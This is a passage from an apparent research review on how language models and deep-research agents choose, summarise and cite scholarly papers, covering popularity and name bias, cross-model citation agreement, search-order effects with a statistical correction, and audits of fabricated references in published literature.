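Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, reused these papers and added lists from Claude Sonnet 4.5. They drew a network of the citations among the papers in each reference list and trained classifiers to tell the human lists from GPT-4o's. A classifier that used only the shape of the network was right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that also used the meaning of the titles reached about 93%. One trained on GPT-4o's lists also identified Claude's with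 about 72% accuracy, so the two models' lists share some distinguishing features. Mobini and colleagues did not establish what those features are, but their result means that an editor could not spot a model's list from its citation links, which look much like those in a human list.

The preference for famous papers also appears in newer models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI, and confirmed 40,529 of the 69,557 they named. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 in the fields as a whole. Between 77% and 92% of the confirmed papers were free to read, compared with only about half of the literature. Free papers probably appear more often in training data.

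The comparison with field medians exaggerates the problem, because Naser's prompts asked for "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references. A person given the same request would also name famous papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by matching human and model citations by purpose, such as supporting a claim or mentioning background. Models cited papers with 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as the papers people cited for the same purpose. The ratio for GPT-5.1 was 3.6. The difference was largest for citations that support a claim.

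Models also cited papers by smaller teams. For background mentions, the average team was only 30% to 61% as large as in the human citations. People often use such mentions to cite benchmarks and papers by big consortia. The human lists are not an ideal selection either, as Sahu and colleagues argued about papers cited for reasons other than their topic, so a model's list can differ from a human one without being worse.

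### Why counting confirmed references may exaggerate the bias

A reference that does not exist has no citation count, so these audits measure citations only for the references they could confirm. A model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, because its training data mentions that paper more often. Suppose a model names five papers with 1,000 citations each and five with 50, but garbles the titles of four of the less-cited papers. The confirmed list then contains five famous papers and one lesser-known one, so its median is 1,000 citations, even though half of the papers behind the original list had only 50.

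In Algaba and colleagues' machine-learning audit, GPT-4 more often named a real paper where the human authors had cited a famous one. In Naser's audit, 58% of the unconfirmed references came close to matching a real paper. He checked a sample of 75 of these and found that 71 were real papers. If papers referenced with slightly wrong details are less well known than the confirmed ones, leaving them out raises the median citation count.

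This cannot explain the whole gap. In their larger audit, Algaba and colleagues selected from the human lists just as favourably. If GPT-4o had named 13 real papers for an article with 30 references, for example, they compared those 13 with the 13 most cited references in the human list. GPT-4o's were still more cited, which would not have happened if its list had resembled the human one and only lost the obscure half. When the machine-learning audit compared each confirmed suggestion with the human reference at the same point in the text, the gap shrank only from 1,326 citations to 1,257.

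Of Naser's ten models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest median citation counts, at 362 and 359, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also had the highest failure rate. This suggests that the loss of obscure references isn't the main cause. If it were, the models with the most failures should have had the most famous papers left. Perhaps these two models generate references to obscure papers more often and so fail more often. A model that names only classics would look very accurate, so a low rate of non-existent references doesn't show that its selection is balanced.

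The preference for famous papers is therefore real, but its exact size is uncertain. The figures for references confirmed to exist may still be the relevant ones for someone writing a review, because a careful author deletes any reference that cannot be found and is left with the famous ones.

### Author names

Besides a paper's fame, the gender suggested by its authors' names could influence a model's choice. Jiangen He (2026) tested this in *Who Gets Cited?*, using 660 articles from 22 fields. For each article, four models received lists of 20, 30 or 48 papers that the article had really cited, with invented author names, and had to choose the ten most relevant. Each paper appeared under male names in some lists and female names in others, so its content could not explain any difference in selection.

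He measured the bias as the difference between the selection rates for male and female names, divided by their sum. A value of 0 means equal treatment, and 1 means that the model chose only papers with male names. GPT-4o's averages ranged from 0.009 to 0.042, depending on the mix of names, so it chose a paper about 2% to 9% more often under male names (for the upper figure, 1.042/0.958 is about 1.09). Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku instead tended to favour whichever gender was in the majority, by about 3% to 6%. None of the models showed a significant bias when the list had equal numbers of male and female names.

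These effects are small, well under one paper in a list of ten, but he found them in nearly every field for GPT-4o, and they grew with the size of the list. An instruction to treat all authors neutrally barely helped, and it strengthened the bias towards the majority when most of the names were female.

However, Jiangen He cites a 2024 study by Tian and colleagues, who found that biases by gender, ethnicity and country were weaker in model recommendations than in real citations, or even slightly corrected. Both findings can be right, because Jiangen He compared identical papers under different names, while Tian and colleagues compared recommendations with real citations. A model could add a small bias of its own and still produce a more balanced list than a typical human author would.

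### Choosing when nobody can see which papers are famous

A model that names papers from memory may favour famous ones because it remembers them better. A search tool removes the need to remember papers by giving the model titles and abstracts to choose from. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how models choose in this situation. They collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. Each paper had between 50 and 500 citations, which excluded both classics and obscure work. The models saw each paper's real title and abstract with an invented surname and a random year, but not its journal or citation count.

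Alemohammad and colleagues had eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each write 120 short texts about knowledge distillation, half of them reviews and half arguments for a position. For each text, the model received a random panel of 30 papers from a pool of 120 and could cite at most ten, so each paper appeared in about 30 of a model's 120 panels. As a baseline, the researchers kept the panel and the number of citations for each prompt but picked the cited papers at random.

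They used two measures of citation concentration. The first is the share of all citations that go to the most cited tenth, here the top 12 papers. The second is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use for market shares:

HHI = Σ (citations to paper *j* ÷ all citations)²

If all 120 papers were cited equally often, the index would be 1/120. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is easier to interpret because it gives the number of equally cited papers that would produce the same concentration. The table shows five of the eleven models, including those with the highest and lowest top-tenth shares.

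| Model | Share going to the top tenth | Equivalent number of equally cited papers | Papers never cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 68 | 15 |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 65 | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1% | 70 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.2% | 78 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3% | 83 | 2 |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 110 | 0 |

Even with random choice, the most-cited tenth of papers gets more than 10% of the citations, because some papers are picked more often by chance. Each model made about 1,200 citations, an average of ten per paper. With random choice, the top 12 papers received about 16 citations each. With the models, the top 12 received between 23 and 30 each. A typical paper was offered only about 30 times, so the models cited their top papers most of the times they were offered.

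The smaller and older models tended to concentrate their choices less, although GPT-5 mini's top-tenth share was slightly higher than GPT-5's. These results don't suggest that better models will choose more broadly.

### How unlikely the uncited papers are

Between 2 and 20 of the 120 papers received no citations at all from a given model. A short calculation shows how surprising this is. A paper has a 1/4 chance of being in any one panel, because each panel contains 30 of the 120 papers. A model that cites ten of the 30 cites a paper about a third of the time when it is shown. If the model has no favourites, the chance that a given text cites the paper is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12, and the chance that none of the 120 texts cites it is:

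(1 − 1/12)^120 ≈ 0.00003

That gives each paper about a 3 in 100,000 chance of going uncited. Across 120 papers, the expected number of uncited ones is 0.0035, so an uncited paper should turn up in about one of every 285 repetitions of the whole experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5, the least selective model, still left two papers uncited.

The calculation assumes that the model cites at the same rate in every text. If the rate varies between texts but the average stays the same, the probability is even smaller. The calculation also treats the papers as independent, though they compete for ten places. Alemohammad and colleagues therefore repeated the random choice 4,000 times with the real panels and limits, and never found more than one uncited paper. The models must have consistently favoured some papers over others, though the calculation doesn't show whether those preferences were reasonable.

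### Different companies, similar preferences

Alemohammad and colleagues call the result citation monoculture, which means that different models choose largely the same papers from the same candidates. To measure it, they calculated how much more or less often than chance each model cited each of the 120 papers, then compared the models. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, the average correlation between models was 0.65, or 0.71 after a correction for random noise. With the correction, average correlations were 0.77 to 0.83 for pairs from the same company and not much lower, at 0.63 to 0.70, for pairs from different companies.

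The models also agreed on individual papers. In 2.5% of cases, all eleven cited the same paper from the same panel. If they had chosen independently at the same overall rate, this would have happened about five times in a million. In 19% of cases, none of them cited the paper, compared with about 1% if they had chosen independently. This suggests that authors could miss the same papers even when they use products from different companies.

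A model can still give different answers to the same task. When GPT-5 mini repeated the task with identical panels, it kept roughly seven of its ten citations per text, but its overall preferences in the two runs had a correlation of 0.97. Bender, Bergstrom and West's complaints about uniformity and randomness can therefore both apply to the same tool. A researcher who runs it twice gets two different lists and may take the difference as a sign of breadth.

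Combining models only partly reduced the excess overlap between reference lists. Two lists of ten papers from separate random panels share 10 × 10 / 120 = 0.83 papers on average by chance. Two lists from a typical single model shared about 0.50 papers more than that, and two lists from an equal mixture of all eleven models shared 0.36 more. Alemohammad and colleagues then searched for the mixture with the least excess overlap. On prompts they had not used to choose it, that mixture still had about 55% of a typical model's excess.

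The best mixture used only the three least concentrated of the eleven models. Using the least concentrated model alone left about 60% of the excess, so most of the improvement came from avoiding the most selective models, and little from diversity.

The excess is only half a paper partly because two random panels share just 7.5 papers on average, which leaves few opportunities to pick the same one. When leading models chose from the same panel, their lists overlapped about twice as much as chance would predict. For lists of ten from a panel of 30, that means six or seven shared papers instead of 3.3. Researchers who put the same question to tools with similar indexes are closer to the same-panel case.

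### What the models respond to

The models could have recognised the wording of papers from their training data and remembered which ones people cite. To test this, Alemohammad and colleagues had each of the eleven models rewrite all 120 titles and abstracts, and GPT-5 mini then repeated the experiment on every version. Four of the versions kept the meaning but shared at most 5% of their five-word sequences with the original. GPT-5 mini's preferences hardly changed, with corrected correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 between the original and rewritten versions. The correlation fell furthest, to about 0.92, for two versions that summarised the abstracts and lost some of their meaning.

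They also moved each title and abstract to another record, leaving the surname, year and list position unchanged. GPT-5 mini's preference followed the text almost completely. The invented surname and year still accounted for about 5% of the variation in how often it cited the papers, mostly because of the surname, which carried no information about the work.

The models tended to favour papers about the core method, with words such as "teacher", "student" and "feature" in their abstracts, over papers that applied the method to speech, video or medicine. *Distilling Knowledge by Mimicking Features* was one of the favourites, and a paper on detecting objects in 3D was among the least popular. A simple index of such words had a correlation of 0.54 with the models' shared preferences. The analysis was exploratory and the researchers chose the keywords themselves, so it describes the pattern only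 roughly.

The paraphrase test rules out memory of exact wording as the explanation, but a model might still recognise a well-known paper from its ideas. Models may favour the same papers because they absorbed a citation consensus in training, or because they rate the same abstracts as sounding central to the subject. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both explanations open.

### Adding papers written by models

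Future reviewers will choose from a literature that includes papers written with AI. To simulate this, Alemohammad and colleagues added the 120 texts from each round to the collection and asked the models to write again. After 11 more rounds, the collection held 1,440 papers, only 120 of them real. The experiment used four OpenAI and four Google models. The Claude models were dropped because they kept citing more than ten papers.

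As real papers became rarer, the models cited them more often when they appeared. The rate rose from 33% at the start to an average of 63% in the last round, and to 92% for the model with the strongest preference. The rate for model-written papers stayed between 27% and 34%. But by the last round, a panel of 30 papers contained only 2.4 real ones on average, and real papers' share of all citations had fallen from 100% to 15.6%, which was still nearly double their 8.3% share of the collection.

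Competition explains part of the rise. A real paper was more likely to be cited when its panel contained fewer other real papers, even among panels from the same round. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, each additional real paper lowered the chance by about three percentage points. Competition cannot explain the whole rise, because the models also became less likely to cite the model-written papers from later rounds.

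Each model still favoured some model-written papers over others, but the models no longer agreed much on which. The correlation between models was 0.68 for real papers and 0.20 for model-written papers. This may be because the models had learned something about the real papers in training, while the new ones were not in their training data. The experiment gives little evidence that a shared preference will carry over unchanged to an AI-written literature.

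The simulation also lacks the feedback that the Matthew effect requires, because every paper in the collection had the same chance of appearing in the next panel, however often the models had cited it. A real search tool that ranks by citation count would make papers with early citations more visible, which could concentrate citations further.

### Whether a shared preference is a fault

Bias would produce high concentration and agreement, but so would sound and consistent judgement. Random choice is a useful baseline for detecting a preference, but a good reviewer would have preferences too. Suppose a reader ranked the 120 papers once, entirely on merit, and always cited the ten best in each panel. The 12 best papers would get about 30% of the citations or more, and about half of the 120 would never be cited. By these measures, that reader's citations would be at least as concentrated as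 those of any of the eleven models.

The task makes this ambiguity worse. Every prompt had the same broad topic, knowledge distillation or model compression, and a paper on the core method is arguably a better choice for a ten-reference overview than one on 3D object detection. The opposite might be true for a review of 3D object detection, but the experiment did not test whether the models would then change their choice.

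Alemohammad and colleagues tested this by giving the task to eight experts. If the models favoured certain papers simply because they were relevant, competent readers should have favoured the same ones. Together, the experts completed 53 of the 120 prompts. On those prompts, their top-tenth share was 18.9%, almost exactly the 18.7% expected from random choice, while the eleven models ranged from 24.5% to 31.9%. The experts only selected papers, whereas the models also wrote a text, but the models' choices were still concentrated when they only had to select.

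This comparison is the weakest part of the study. One expert completed 41 of the 53 prompts, so we can learn little from it about how experts differ. That expert's choices alone also matched the random baseline (19.6% compared with 19.9%), so combining people with different preferences doesn't explain why the choices look random. The expert faced the same question each time and showed no measurable preference for any paper, perhaps because all of them seemed equally suitable, or because the expert got tired or deliberately varied the choices.

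Choices that look random are not necessarily good ones. Alemohammad and colleagues estimate that any preference the experts had was at most 7.5% as strong as an average model's. This supports the claim that the models chose differently from these experts, but it does not show that the models chose badly, because nobody judged whether the experts' or the models' lists would have made the better review.

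The limit of ten citations also matters. In trial runs without it, the models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices were indistinguishable from random ones. A thesis chapter with 200 references may have room for most of the relevant papers, in which case the shared preference would do little harm. A short AI-written answer with eight or ten sources, or the introduction to a research article, is much closer to the experiment.

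The experiment covers one topic in computer science and excludes papers with fewer than 50 citations. It provides strong evidence that these models have stable and similar preferences when they must choose a few papers on that topic. It does not show whether published reference lists have narrowed as a result, because authors can add papers and reject the model's suggestions.

### Choosing with an AI tool

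A researcher can reduce the influence of a model's preferences by deciding what counts as relevant before seeing any suggestions. Systematic reviewers already do this with inclusion criteria, and a narrative reviewer can write down two or three. The tool should then check each candidate paper against the criteria separately. The models' preferences appeared when papers competed for a limited number of places, as they do when a reviewer asks for the ten best. Removing the limit without adding criteria doesn't solve the problem, because the models accepted nearly everything when they had neither. Alemohammad and colleagues did not test written criteria, so the reviewer still needs to check the result.

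Removing authors' names, journals and citation counts from the list before giving it to the model also helps. This prevents the kind of bias that Jiangen He measured, but not a preference for certain kinds of abstract.

The next check is to compare the chosen papers with the full candidate pool by median citation count, publication years, methods and countries studied. This requires keeping a copy of the pool. Suppose 120 papers meet the criteria, and 40 of them are about practical applications. The tool recommends 30 papers, but only three are about applications. A random selection of 30 would contain about ten, and would contain three or fewer less than 1% of the time. The difference may be justified if the review is about theory. Otherwise, the reviewer should read the applied papers that the tool left out.

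When several models recommend the same paper, their agreement is good evidence that the paper exists, because models seldom invent the same title. Naser found that when only one model named a reference from memory, it matched a real paper 16.5% of the time, compared with 95.6% when three or more named it. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the paper belongs in the review. Models with similar preferences will recommend it for the same reasons, so asking three of them may be little more informative than asking one model three times.

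The papers that no model chose deserve more attention than the ones they all chose. If there are too many to read, the reviewer can read a random sample. Suppose the models reject 100 candidates, five of which should have been included. A sample of 20 has a 68% chance of containing at least one of the five, and a sample of 40 has a 93% chance. If the sample contains a paper that belongs in the review, the reviewer should read the other rejected papers too.

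## Drawing the conclusion: how the papers read shape the answer

After choosing papers, a reviewer has to work out what they show together. A deep research agent doesn't separate these steps, and it writes its report from whatever papers it had opened when it stopped searching. The report can describe each paper correctly and still give a misleading answer, because the papers may not be typical of the evidence.

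### Accurate citations, misleading conclusion

Suppose ten studies have tested the same claim. Five support it (+1 each) and five oppose it (−1 each), so the average score is 0. An agent reads three supporting studies and one opposing study, then stops. The average of these four is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5, and the agent reports that most studies support the claim. It cites all four and summarises each one accurately, so a reader who checks every citation will find nothing wrong.

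Some imbalance is luck. An agent that picked four of the ten studies at random would get three or more supporting ones 26% of the time. But it would get three or more opposing ones just as often, so the errors would cancel out over many reviews. If the search is more likely to turn up supporting studies, most of the errors will favor the supporting side.

Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues argue in *DeepFact* (2026) that the usual way of checking an AI report misses this problem. Checking whether a claim follows from its cited source can pass a claim even if that source is outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. They instead checked claims from 15 deep research reports in five fields against the wider literature. Of the claims they had not deliberately falsified, 27% were unsupported. They sampled important claims at high risk of error, so the share in a whole report is probably lower. The 27% also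 includes claims that misstate their own source, so the share that match their source but conflict with other research would be lower still.

### How early finds steer the search

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a search can become one-sided. An early supporting paper leads the agent to write similar queries and open more supporting results, and the agent may stop before it reaches any opposing evidence. *Don't Stop Early* (Choubey, Huang and colleagues) also lists stopping too early among the main failures of deep research tools for businesses.

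Xiao and colleagues tested how what an agent finds early affects its later queries by running pairs of searches with Open Deep Research, a public agent. Both searches in a pair began with the same query, but one listed supporting documents first and the other listed opposing documents first. By the fourth round, 64% of the pairs had produced different queries. The researchers had set the model to always give the same output for the same input, so the queries differed because the agent had read different documents.

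*Explore Before Committing* (Ruochen Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in the search records of other agents. When an agent had several plausible directions, it would follow one before comparing them, then run searches that reinforced it. The paper's system, HypoSearch, writes several short hypotheses, explores them in separate searches of limited length, and compares the evidence before going further. It raised one model's score on a benchmark from 46.7 to 60.0. The benchmark measures correct answers, so the gain doesn't show that the agent collected more balanced evidence.

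The first steps of a search also influence its answer the most. Zhai and colleagues ran an agent ten times on each of 20 questions, making the model's output more random at one step while keeping the other steps as fixed as possible. When they added randomness only at the first step, two runs gave different answers 51% to 55% of the time, depending on how much they added. When they added it only at the third step, two runs gave different answers 32% to 35% of the time. The agent's findings also varied more between runs than its citations did, so it sometimes drew different findings from the same sources.

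Agents may also make less use of what they find later. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examined six agents, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The agents used far fewer passages from later searches than from early ones, even when the later searches returned more relevant material. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect". They chose the 100 test questions because these tended to provoke errors, so the effect may be weaker in everyday use.

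They also report that the agents preferred evidence that many sources repeat. They grouped similar passages and looked at the most relevant quarter of the groups. The agents ignored 84% of the small groups but only 74% of the large ones. Such a preference could matter a lot in a literature review, where one careful study may contradict a result that dozens of papers repeat. However, a group counted as used if the agent used any passage in it, so large groups had more chances to count. If an agent had a 5% chance of using each passage, it would use 10% of groups with two passages and 26% of groups with six. Some of the difference would therefore appear even without a preference for repeated evidence.

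### Changing only the order of the results

To measure how much order affects a conclusion, Xiao and colleagues used 200 questions from MS2, a dataset built from medical systematic reviews. Each question had its own pool of about 16 candidate studies, for a total of 3,169. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds and selected one study in each. For each study, the dataset gives the probability that it reported a significant increase in the outcome and the probability that it reported a significant decrease. The score was the probability of an increase minus the probability of a decrease, so it could range from −1 to +1.

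The researchers listed the same pool of studies in two orders, one with the supporting studies first and the other with the opposing studies first. The answer, calculated as the average score of the studies the agent had read, differed by 0.24 between the two orders. That is about half the change in the four-study example above, where replacing one supporting study with an opposing one would shift the average by 0.5. The average of the studies read also differed by 0.17 from the average of the whole pool.

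The effect of order varied widely between tests. It was about 0.04 on a separate set of 200 MS2 questions, but 0.58 after two documents when Open Deep Research searched for evidence on 36 debate claims. One likely reason is that most documents in a debate collection clearly support or oppose a claim, while many medical studies find no significant difference. Reviewers therefore have more reason to worry about order when the literature is sharply divided.

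### Correcting for what the agent did not read

Xiao and colleagues also developed a correction, similar to how a pollster who has reached too many older people gives more weight to each younger person's answer.

1. Before the search, a statistical model predicts the score of every paper in the pool from information available without opening it. The average prediction is the starting estimate.
2. When the agent opens a paper, the method subtracts the predicted score from the real one.
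3. It gives this difference more weight if the agent was unlikely to choose that paper, or unlikely to continue searching for that long.
4. It averages the weighted differences over the planned number of rounds and adds the result to the starting estimate.

As a formula:

corrected estimate = *m̄* + (1/*K*) × Σ (*Yₜ* − *mₜ*) / (*N* × *pₜ* × *sₜ*)

Here *m̄* is the average predicted score for all *N* papers, and *K* is the maximum number of rounds. For the paper opened in round *t*, *Yₜ* is the real score, *mₜ* is the predicted score, and *pₜ* is the probability that the agent would choose it. *sₜ* is the probability that the search would reach round *t*.

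In the example with ten studies, suppose the model predicts 0 for all of them and the agent always completes four rounds, so *sₜ* is 1. In each round, the agent has a 15% chance of choosing each supporting study and a 5% chance of choosing each opposing one. These chances stay constant because it can choose the same study twice. It again opens three supporting studies and one opposing study. Each supporting study contributes 1/(10 × 0.15) ≈ 0.67, and the opposing study contributes −1/(10 × 0.05) = −2. The four contributions add up to 0, so the corrected estimate equals the true average of 0.

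The correction is right on average, but it can be far off after a short search. In this example, the agent has a 32% chance of opening four supporting studies and no opposing ones, and the corrected estimate is then +0.67. Xiao and colleagues therefore move the estimate part of the way back towards the average prediction, a technique known as shrinkage:

final estimate = *m̄* + *λ* × (corrected estimate − *m̄*)

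On MS2 they set *λ* to about 0.55, which would reduce +0.67 to +0.37. They also limit the result to between −1 and +1. The table gives the results for the 200 questions, averaged over the two models.

| Method | Average error | Difference between the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the studies read | 0.174 | 0.245 |
| Prediction alone | 0.257 | 0 |
| Correction without shrinkage | 0.189 | 0.263 |
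| Correction with shrinkage | 0.158 | 0.148 |

The full method reduced the error by 9% and the difference between orders by 39%. Without shrinkage, the correction did slightly worse than the plain average on both measures, because four studies are too few for the weights to even out. The prediction alone doesn't depend on order, since it doesn't use what the agent reads, but it was the least accurate.

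### Limits of the correction

The method reduced Open Deep Research's error more on the debate claims, from 0.57 to 0.23 after two documents. The prediction alone had an error of 0.24, so nearly all of this improvement came from predicting the whole pool rather than from reweighting what the agent had read.

In another test on debate claims, with up to ten rounds, the correction reduced the average error from 0.41 to 0.31. But when Xiao and colleagues sorted each answer into positive, neutral or negative, the corrected answer fell in a different category from the pool's 52% of the time, compared with 42% for the plain average. A simpler method, which moved the plain average towards the typical answer to other questions, had a lower error (0.24) and chose the wrong category 39% of the time, though the order of the documents affected it more. For a reviewer who mainly wants to know which way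 the evidence points, the correction is not yet a clear improvement.

Few users could apply the method anyway, because it requires the probability of every choice the agent made. Xiao and colleagues had these probabilities because they ran the searches in a system that recorded them, but users of commercial products rarely have them. If the agent has no chance of opening some papers, for example because it never looks past the first page of results, the method can give only a range. In one simulation, the search could reach an average of 3.6% of the pool, and the range covered about 96% of the scale. Both models that searched MS2 were small by current standards, so agents that use larger ones may be more or less sensitive to order.

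A perfect correction would recover only the average of the candidate pool, which may differ from the truth, since the pool lacks any paper the first search missed. The tests also gave every study equal weight, so a badly designed study with 20 participants counted as much as a trial with 2,000. Xiao and colleagues say their target describes a chosen pool, not the final answer to the research question.

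The correction also hides the effect of order. If it works, it gives the same answer whichever papers come first, so someone who compared the two corrected answers would wrongly conclude that order made no difference. Measuring the effect requires running the search in both orders and comparing the uncorrected results. An ordinary user can do this without knowing any probabilities.

### How criticism disappears

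Even with a balanced set of papers, a model may not be critical enough of them. *Citing Less Critically* compares how people and models describe the work they cite. The researchers took 1,746 papers from three language-technology conferences held in 2025 and removed each sentence that contained a citation. They gave six models the sentences before and after the gap, along with the paper's title and section heading, and asked for a replacement that cited real papers. Some of the papers the models cited do not exist. Another model then labelled each original and replacement sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it, or merely mentioning it.

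About 19% of the human citations were contrasting, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the models' citations. Where a person wrote a contrasting citation, the models wrote a supporting one in 12.5% to 31.1% of cases. The reverse happened in only 3.6% to 7.6% of cases. In one example, the human authors cited a paper to say that language models fail at a practical form of reasoning about other people's minds. GPT-5.1 cited a different paper in the same place and wrote that language models can show this kind of ability.

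The models wrote something favourable where an expert had seen a reason to object. They had no access to the sentences they were replacing, so they were not reversing a criticism they had read. The difference was clear in discussion sections, where authors weigh up what their results mean. People wrote contrasting citations more often there than they did on average across sections, while all six models wrote them less often than their own average.

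Web search did not solve the problem in a smaller test with GPT-5.1. The researchers selected 599 gaps in which the human citations were split evenly between the three types. The model wrote contrasting citations in 10.9% of these gaps from memory and 10.2% with live search, compared with 33.4% for the human authors. Giving the model the full paragraph and the paper's abstract also made little difference. When models did write contrasting citations, the papers they chose were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than those people chose for the same purpose, so they may miss recent challenges to an accepted result. Some of this age difference arises because the newest papers appeared after the models' training, but a smaller difference remained for papers published before 2024.

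The figures probably overstate the loss of criticism somewhat. Three people labelled a sample of the original sentences and GPT-5.1's versions. By their majority vote, the contrasting share fell from 26% in the originals to 18% in GPT-5.1's versions, compared with a fall from 35% to 19% according to the AI judge. "Contrasting" also includes routine remarks that an earlier method is slower or less accurate than the new one, which matter less than evidence against a finding. All of the papers come from one field, in which nearly every author has to explain why a new method beats the old ones.

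### How findings lose their limits

A summary can also make a result sound more general than the study supports. A trial may report that a drug reduced pain in 120 women over 60, and the summary may say that the drug reduces pain. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries by ten models for such changes. It counted three types of broad claim: statements about a whole category without a quantity, results stated in the present tense instead of the past, and recommendations for action.

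The odds of a broad claim were about twice as high in the models' summaries of abstracts as in the abstracts themselves. Summaries by DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and test. Those by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts. For 100 medical articles that experts had also summarised, the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' summaries.

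Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad claim, compared with simply asking for a summary. ChatGPT-4o's rate of overgeneralisation on medical abstracts rose from 45% to 60%. Setting the models to give their least random output reduced the odds by about three-quarters, but most chat products don't offer that setting.

Some of these changes, such as turning "reduced" into "reduces", are less serious than recommending a treatment that the authors did not recommend. More than half of the original abstracts already contained a broad claim. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so current ones may do better or worse. But the problem grows when a tool combines several summaries. Suppose a treatment works in older patients and fails in younger ones. If the summaries leave out the patients' ages, two compatible studies seem to contradict each other,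 and if the agent read only the study of older patients, the treatment seems to work for everyone.

### Checking a conclusion against the evidence

A reviewer can test a conclusion without access to the agent's internal records, although it takes some reading.

1. **Search separately for opposing evidence.** The reviewer starts a new session, so that the first report cannot influence the search, and asks for studies that found no effect, found the opposite effect, failed to replicate the result, or criticised the method. The same inclusion criteria should apply to these papers as to the others.
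2. **Tabulate the studies before reading the summary.** For each study, the reviewer records the direction and size of the result, the design, the number and type of participants, and any serious weakness. This information should come from the papers, because the summary may have dropped a qualification. Retracted studies don't belong in the table.
3. **Reverse the order of the papers.** The reviewer gives the tool the same papers twice in separate sessions, once with the supporting studies first and once with the opposing studies first, and asks for a conclusion each time.
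4. **Compare the summary with the table.** The reviewer checks whether the stated direction matches the better studies, whether the summary mentions the strongest opposing evidence, and whether its claims go beyond the people or conditions studied.

Searching separately for opposing studies can make the evidence look more balanced than it is. Suppose 30 studies support a claim and five oppose it. If the reviewer searches once for each side and each search returns five papers, the evidence would look evenly split. The second search can find missing papers, but the number of results doesn't show how common opposing findings are. To judge that, the reviewer needs as complete a set of relevant studies as possible.

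A single run in each order is hard to interpret, because the tool might give different answers even if the order stayed the same. Three runs in each order are better. Suppose the tool reaches a favourable conclusion in all three runs with supporting studies first and in none of the other three. If order had no effect, three favourable answers out of six would all fall in that group only one time in 20. This tests only how the tool combines a fixed set of papers. To test the search as well, the reviewer can phrase the question in favour of the claim in one session and against it in another, and compare which papers the agent opens.

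For the ten studies in the earlier example, a condensed version of the table might look like this:

| Studies | Result | Design | Opened by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Support the claim | Small, no control group | 3 |
| 1 | Supports the claim | Small controlled trial | 0 |
| 3 | Oppose the claim | Large controlled trials | 1 |
| 2 | Oppose the claim | Small, no control group | 0 |

The agent reported that most studies support the claim, which is true of the four it read. But the full set of ten in the table is evenly split. The simple average of 0 is also misleading, because it counts every study equally. Three of the four controlled trials oppose the claim, and those three are large, so on this evidence the claim is probably false.

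A reviewer who disagrees with the tool is sometimes wrong. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in reports from their own fields, including 143 claims with known answers. Working alone, the specialists judged 61% of these correctly. They then saw an agent's verdicts and evidence and could revise their own verdicts. Their accuracy was 80% after one round and 91% after three rounds with stronger agents. In the first round, seeing the agent's work led them to correct a mistake on 22% of the claims and to abandon a correct answer on 3%. They corrected none of their mistakes on claims the agent had also got wrong, so the gain seems to have come from the new evidence rather than from a second look. When the summary and the table disagree, the reviewer should therefore ask the tool which study and passage support its version, then read that passage before changing either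 one.

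## Checking references: whether each source exists, still stands and supports the claim

A reviewer has to confirm that a cited work exists before comparing a passage from it with a summary. This is the simplest check on a reference because the answer is yes or no. In 2026, two research teams ran it on millions of published papers.

### Two audits of published references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host papers that have not been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers looked up each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which matched 95.1% of the references. They used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and clean up garbled titles, then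 searched again and finally tried Google Scholar.

A real reference can remain unmatched because the databases may not cover an obscure journal. The share of unmatched references was fairly steady until late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treated it as ordinary error and counted only the rise above it. Suppose 1.2% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.5% do now. Out of 100,000 new references, 1,500 are unmatched, and ordinary error accounts for 1,200 of them. That leaves an estimated 300 non-existent references, but the calculation cannot identify which ones they are.

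By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers the social sciences, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained an estimated 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. This estimate includes the effect of anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. But the excess was larger in arXiv papers whose abstracts showed signs of AI writing, which suggests that language models caused much of it.

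Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, looked for individual cases instead. They took almost 2.5 million papers from the open-access part of PubMed Central, covering January 2023 to mid-February 2026. These papers contained 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article. They compared each reference with the record under its number and used filters and a language model to set aside mismatches that were only differences in formatting. They counted a remaining reference as fabricated only if they could not find it in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex or Google Scholar.

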